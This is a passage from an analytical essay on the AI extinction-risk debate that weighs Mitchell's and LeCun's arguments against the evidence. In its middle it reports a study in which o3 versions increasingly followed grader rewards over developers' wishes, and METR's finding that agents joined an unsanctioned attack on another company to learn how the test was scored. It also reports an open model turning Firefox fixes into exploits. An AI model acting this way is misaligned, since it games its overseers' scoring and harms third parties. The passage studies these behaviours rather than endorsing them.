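Byrnes thought Mitchell was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. He gave the example of astronomers who see a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer each year. Nobody would call the chance that the aliens will wipe people out negligible, even though it would be impossible to produce a validated mathematical model of it. The example shows that a danger can be serious before anyone can calculate it. It is less effective against Mitchell because the astronomers can see the fleet, while she disputes whether there is a comparable threat and doesn't think Bengio's benchmarks are reliable evidence of one.

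By the summer of 2026 there was better evidence of what AI could do. An AI model had solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Strogatz raised with Mitchell on the Quanta Magazine podcast. Leaked answers may explain a high score on old programming problems, but they can't explain this result, because no one had a solution to leak. The result makes it much harder to attribute AI's rising abilities to flawed tests, though it isn't evidence that a machine would harm anyone.

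### What Mitchell has changed and what she has kept

In 2023 Mitchell said flatly that AI systems have no desires, but at Princeton in 2025 she was less definite. Asked whether the systems really think, she said that words like "thinking", "beliefs" and "goals" are what Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, called pre-scientific concepts, and that she was not sure the question was meaningful. If nobody can say precisely what a goal is, reporters shouldn't announce that chatbots have goals, and sceptics can't be certain that they don't.

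In July 2025 Mitchell wrote in her newsletter that chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude "are misbehaving in all kinds of ways", and introduced her column for the journal Science, "Why AI chatbots lie to us". So by then she accepted that there was behaviour to explain. That September, in a post called "Magical Thinking on AI", she criticised the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of approaching superintelligence. According to The Decoder's summary, *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she wrote that his examples, such as an AI teaching itself a new language or chatbots pursuing hidden agendas, had ordinary explanations in the training data and that others had debunked them. This is a strong reply about the languages, because a model trained on Bengali text did not teach itself Bengali. It is weaker about the agendas, because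 tracing a model's deception to its training data does not make the model any less deceptive.

In her research, Mitchell asks a narrower question, whether models that get the right answer do so for the right reason. In *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, and asked for both the rule and the answer. When the puzzles came as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy fell sharply, though the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Mitchell and her colleagues reported that accuracy alone can therefore overrate a model's reasoning on text puzzles and underrate it on image puzzles.

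In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell grants that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems, but she also lists failures that no comparably gifted person would make. Researchers at Apple gave models a sum about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small. The answer is 190 whatever their size, but irrelevant details of this kind made every model they tested perform substantially worse. The essay's subtitle includes the phrase "dangerous unknowns", which may suggest more alarm than Mitchell intended. She wrote in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal chose the title, and that she had proposed "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

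Mitchell still holds that bodies matter, that people project minds onto anything fluent, and that success at separate tasks doesn't amount to doing a job. In her 2026 conversation with Strogatz, she said that AI solving every problem Erdős left would not mean the average person had to fear for their job. But she also said a model had been creative in solving the unit distance problem by joining two areas of mathematics. Her son, who is taking a doctorate in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in his field and improve itself. Mitchell wondered whether she would think the same at his age, and said, "I don't know." In 2023 she had seen no evidence that AI was close to anything like this.

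Her new position also weakens her old one. Her argument against Russell assumed that anything brilliant enough to be dangerous would also have common sense. In *Jagged Intelligence* she writes that one skill often predicts another in people but not in AI. A machine that proves theorems but gets a problem about small kiwis wrong is evidence that brilliance can exist without common sense. Russell's climate machine may never exist, but Mitchell can no longer rule it out by assuming that brilliance brings common sense.

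### Does a dangerous machine have to want anything?

Mitchell also makes a more careful claim about desire in *Jagged Intelligence*, where she writes that an LLM has "no self-generated desires or motivations". The word "self-generated" may be only stylistic, but it leaves room for goals that come from a prompt or from training, and recent evidence concerns such goals.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. This is close to a laboratory test of Byrnes's distinction. The researchers had told the models what people wanted, so ignorance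 can't explain the result. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that earns a high score, including doing what the grader rewards. The experiment doesn't establish how often released models do this, since companies add safety training and don't normally plant beliefs about a conflict.

The July 2026 incident happened under less artificial conditions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an unsanctioned attack on another company during a test. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. Mitchell could reasonably object to the word "motive", since METR had to infer it from what the agents wrote and did. She could add that people designed the test and started the agents. But in 2023 she could also point to a researcher who typed in every command, which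 no one did in the 2026 incident.

Mitchell's denial of agency holds if agency means having wishes that don't come from a designer, a prompt or a training run. But people may not meet that standard either, since evolution and upbringing shape their wishes. Whether a machine has agency in this sense also has little bearing on how dangerous it is. Deep Blue had no wish to win, but it beat Garry Kasparov because it chose moves by their predicted results. A system that chooses actions by their predicted effect on a score can do harm without feeling anything, if it runs for long enough and has access to enough of the world. For the same reason, LeCun's point that intelligence brings no wish to dominate doesn't rule out this danger.

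Mitchell's stronger argument is about what the machines cannot do. Taking control from humanity would require many different skills, and a machine with uneven abilities is likely to lack some of them. If a plan has 20 steps and the machine manages each with 90 percent reliability, the whole plan succeeds about 12 percent of the time. LeCun used the same arithmetic against LLMs, and it has the same weakness here, since a machine that notices a mistake may be able to try again. But failed attempts would also give people a chance to notice, which is more reassuring than the idea that the machine wants nothing.

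## Misuse, open research and the harms of today's AI

A machine with uneven abilities is more dangerous when a person can supply the abilities it lacks. In the interview that The Hub published, Griffiths asked Mitchell which of her opponents' arguments she found most credible. She chose the scenario in which a bad actor uses AI to do more harm, calling it "the only plausible one". But she doubted that AI would give anyone a new way to destroy humanity, because an attack would have to get through the many layers of complexity that institutions and technologies add to society. According to Video Highlight, she said on stage that terrorists could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, since instructions for making weapons are already online.

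Layers do protect people, and a rough model shows how much. Say that an attack has to get past five independent obstacles, such as obtaining the materials and escaping the notice of the police, and that each stops 90 percent of attempts. One attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If 1,000 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent

If AI helps attackers enough that each obstacle stops only 80 percent of attempts, the chance rises to 27 percent. The numbers are invented, but in any model of this kind, a tool that makes every obstacle slightly less effective makes the whole defence much less effective. Mitchell's point about online instructions covers only one obstacle. A capable AI might also help a would-be attacker work out why his experiment failed, which a web page can't do.

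Mitchell thinks the layers can change. She agreed with Griffiths that regulation had so far kept gene editing from becoming the threat many people expected, and she was optimistic that governments would do the same with AI. Her reassurance therefore depends partly on governments acting, as Bengio and Tegmark wanted.

### One attacker, many defenders

LeCun argued that misuse could be countered because the good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and will have more powerful AI. In the same set of interviews, he gave the example of social media companies, which use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Two months earlier, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he had said that language models that analyse text, as opposed to the autoregressive kind behind ChatGPT, had made it possible to detect hate speech in most of the world's languages, which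 nobody could do five years before.

Content moderation is unusually easy for defenders. The platform can inspect every post and delete any of them, and a post it misses does limited damage. If its software removes 99 percent of a million harmful posts, 10,000 stay up and the site keeps working, but stopping 99 percent of attempts to release an engineered virus could still end in a pandemic. The example also relies on one company controlling the whole platform, which is the kind of control LeCun wants to limit.

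Tegmark argued that technology keeps increasing the damage one person can do, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. He asked LeCun how he would stop somebody from giving an obedient AI the goal of taking over the world. LeCun replied that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but that there is no reason to believe they always will with AI. That is true, but Tegmark's argument only requires attackers to have the advantage in one field. Biology may be such a field, because a virus can spread while people are still developing and distributing a vaccine.

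Byrnes also objected that LeCun's defenders need powerful AI that reliably does what they want. If nobody knows how to build it, they won't have any, however many defenders there are. LeCun's answer to misuse therefore depends on his claim that engineers can make the design safe.

### The case for openness

LeCun wants AI to be open, so his defence also has to work against people who run their own copy of a model. On stage, he said future systems should be like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing and checking knowledge, and that the public would trust these systems only if they were transparent.

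LeCun had presented much of this case in April 2023, when he and Ng discussed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism". He said that the Ottoman Empire stopped the printing press and its part of the world became an intellectual backwater. In Europe, printing led to a couple of centuries of religious wars, but it also spread science and democracy. The example supports him only if people can recover from the worst harm a technology does, and the motion was about whether they could recover from the harm AI might do.

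LeCun was willing to regulate products, as governments regulate drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. In his view, if a small trial of a product did real harm, its maker should stop deploying it, but this would not justify banning AI research. The distinction works for a chatbot on a company's website but is much harder to apply to an open-weight model, because publishing the trained parameters both shares research and releases a working product.

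Ng argued that AI is less worrying than research on viruses because a government can make a company shut down its servers but can't shut off a pathogen after its release. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, which are more like the pathogen in this respect because people run them on their own machines.

LeCun seems to have grown more worried about corporate power over the following year. In April 2023, when an audience member asked whether he worried that a few companies would soon own all the most advanced models, he said "No", because he expected competition to spread the technology quickly. In early 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He feared that a few companies would control people's whole "information diet". The two answers are compatible if he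 thought competition would prevent the danger unless governments interfered, and he did blame people who want to restrict access to AI for security reasons.

In 2024, California came close to enacting a law of that general kind. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to take precautions against disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. LeCun opposed it, saying it would regulate research because of an imaginary risk, while Bengio supported it. The bill especially worried advocates of open models, because a developer who publishes a model can't stop other people from removing its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. That objection was close to LeCun's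 view that governments should regulate uses of AI.

LeCun's employer, Meta, had an interest in the matter. It earned its money from advertising, so releasing its Llama models openly cost it little and undercut rivals that sold access to theirs. LeCun had long advocated open research and may well have held the same view anywhere, but listeners in 2023 had reason to want evidence beyond his confidence.

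### Extinction and jobs

LeCun has raised the same suspicion about others. In May 2026, after leaving Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, he told Axios, "Don't listen to CEOs." He said they had a vested interest in making their products seem powerful and called their warnings about jobs "extremely destructive", as Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work. LeCun advised people to listen to economists, many of whom doubt it. Angelo also cites hiring data that favour LeCun: 77 percent of 2025 graduates found a job within three months, up from 63.3 percent a year earlier.

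None of this bears on extinction. Economists can count how many graduates find work, but they have no comparable data on whether people will keep control of a superintelligence. The charge of vested interest also applies differently to warnings about jobs and warnings about extinction. An executive who says that his product will replace office workers is advertising it to their employers. Mitchell suspected a similar motive behind extinction warnings, and said in her interview that a product powerful enough to destroy humanity was "great marketing". That may explain some company leaders' statements, but not those of Bengio, who was a professor and wasn't selling a chatbot.

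LeCun combined the two warnings when he said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo found no research on how the warnings about jobs affect such students. A Gallup poll found that 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22 percent a year before, but the poll didn't separate the causes. A frightening forecast can also be correct, so LeCun would still have to show that this one isn't.

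### What open models could do in 2026

By 2026 open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found that from January they lagged by an average of four months on its index of general capability. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for two recent open models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The shortest estimates may be too short, because developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten where they were private.

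These figures support one of LeCun's arguments and weaken another. A short lag means that a few companies can't keep AI's abilities to themselves for long, as he predicted. It also means that defenders with the best closed models are only a few months ahead of anyone who can download an open one. He could reply that defenders also use open models and outnumber attackers, but then the defence would depend on their numbers, and the promise that good people will have more powerful AI would matter much less.

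Safeguards don't make up for the short lead. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI has described open weights as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". According to The Decoder, it also listed benefits, including privacy, lower costs and a model that no provider can change or switch off. The last benefit is a narrower version of LeCun's argument about corporate control.

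A report of 29 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows how a few months' lead in AI can fail to help defenders. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender with a better model might find the flaw first, but publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look. Users' safety then depends on how quickly they receive the update.

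The experiment partly supports LeCun. Every flaw the model exploited already had a fix, so the countermeasure he expected existed before the attack, but it protects only the people who have it.

The test measured what a model can do, so it is not evidence of how often criminals do it. Society would recover from even frequent attacks of this kind, which fits Mitchell's view that it is resilient. But these attacks would be poor evidence about biological attacks, because a software update can't fix the vulnerability that a biological attack exploits.

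### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Mitchell also objected to the debate itself, saying in both her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation, bias and other harms AI already causes. In her closing she criticised Hinton for playing down these harms in comparison with a machine takeover. Nature made much the same argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses.

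A practical reason to focus on present harms is that researchers can measure bias in a system people already use, and its makers can correct it, whereas nobody can do either with a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Mitchell also thought that fear could deprive society of AI's benefits in science, health care and education. On stage she compared warnings about extinction with the unfounded speculation that leads some people to call for restricting or halting vaccines. She is right that people can die when a useful technology is delayed. But people can dismiss wild claims about vaccines because researchers have tested the vaccines in large trials and regulators have reviewed the results, whereas nobody has tested a superintelligence. Tegmark also had medicines in mind when he said that AI companies should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it, so the comparison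 supports his position at least as well as hers.

Byrnes's main objection was that the distraction argument assumes the motion is false. He believes AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction within 50 years, and argued that a risk that large deserves attention even if other serious problems get less. He agreed that nobody should spend time on a minuscule risk, so the size of the risk has to be settled first. He added that by Mitchell's logic any problem distracts from every other, as climate change does from obesity. A commenter replied that priorities do matter, and that a government shouldn't spend billions on rescuing one man from Mars while it neglects cheaper ways to save lives.

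Even if the risk were real, Mitchell could still make the weaker claim that it gets more than its share of attention. That claim needs evidence about where attention goes, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) supplied some in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news items about existential risk from AI, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

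The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, the items also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. One result in the second experiment supported Mitchell's argument: people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the estimate was instead a rise of 0.11 points. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

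A person who reads five headlines and fills in a questionnaire can rate both extinction and present harms at eight out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million to spend or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Grant records and legislative calendars could help test for these effects, but researchers would still have to estimate what funders and lawmakers would have done otherwise, because public alarm about extinction may also have brought AI money and time it would never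 have received, including for work on bias.
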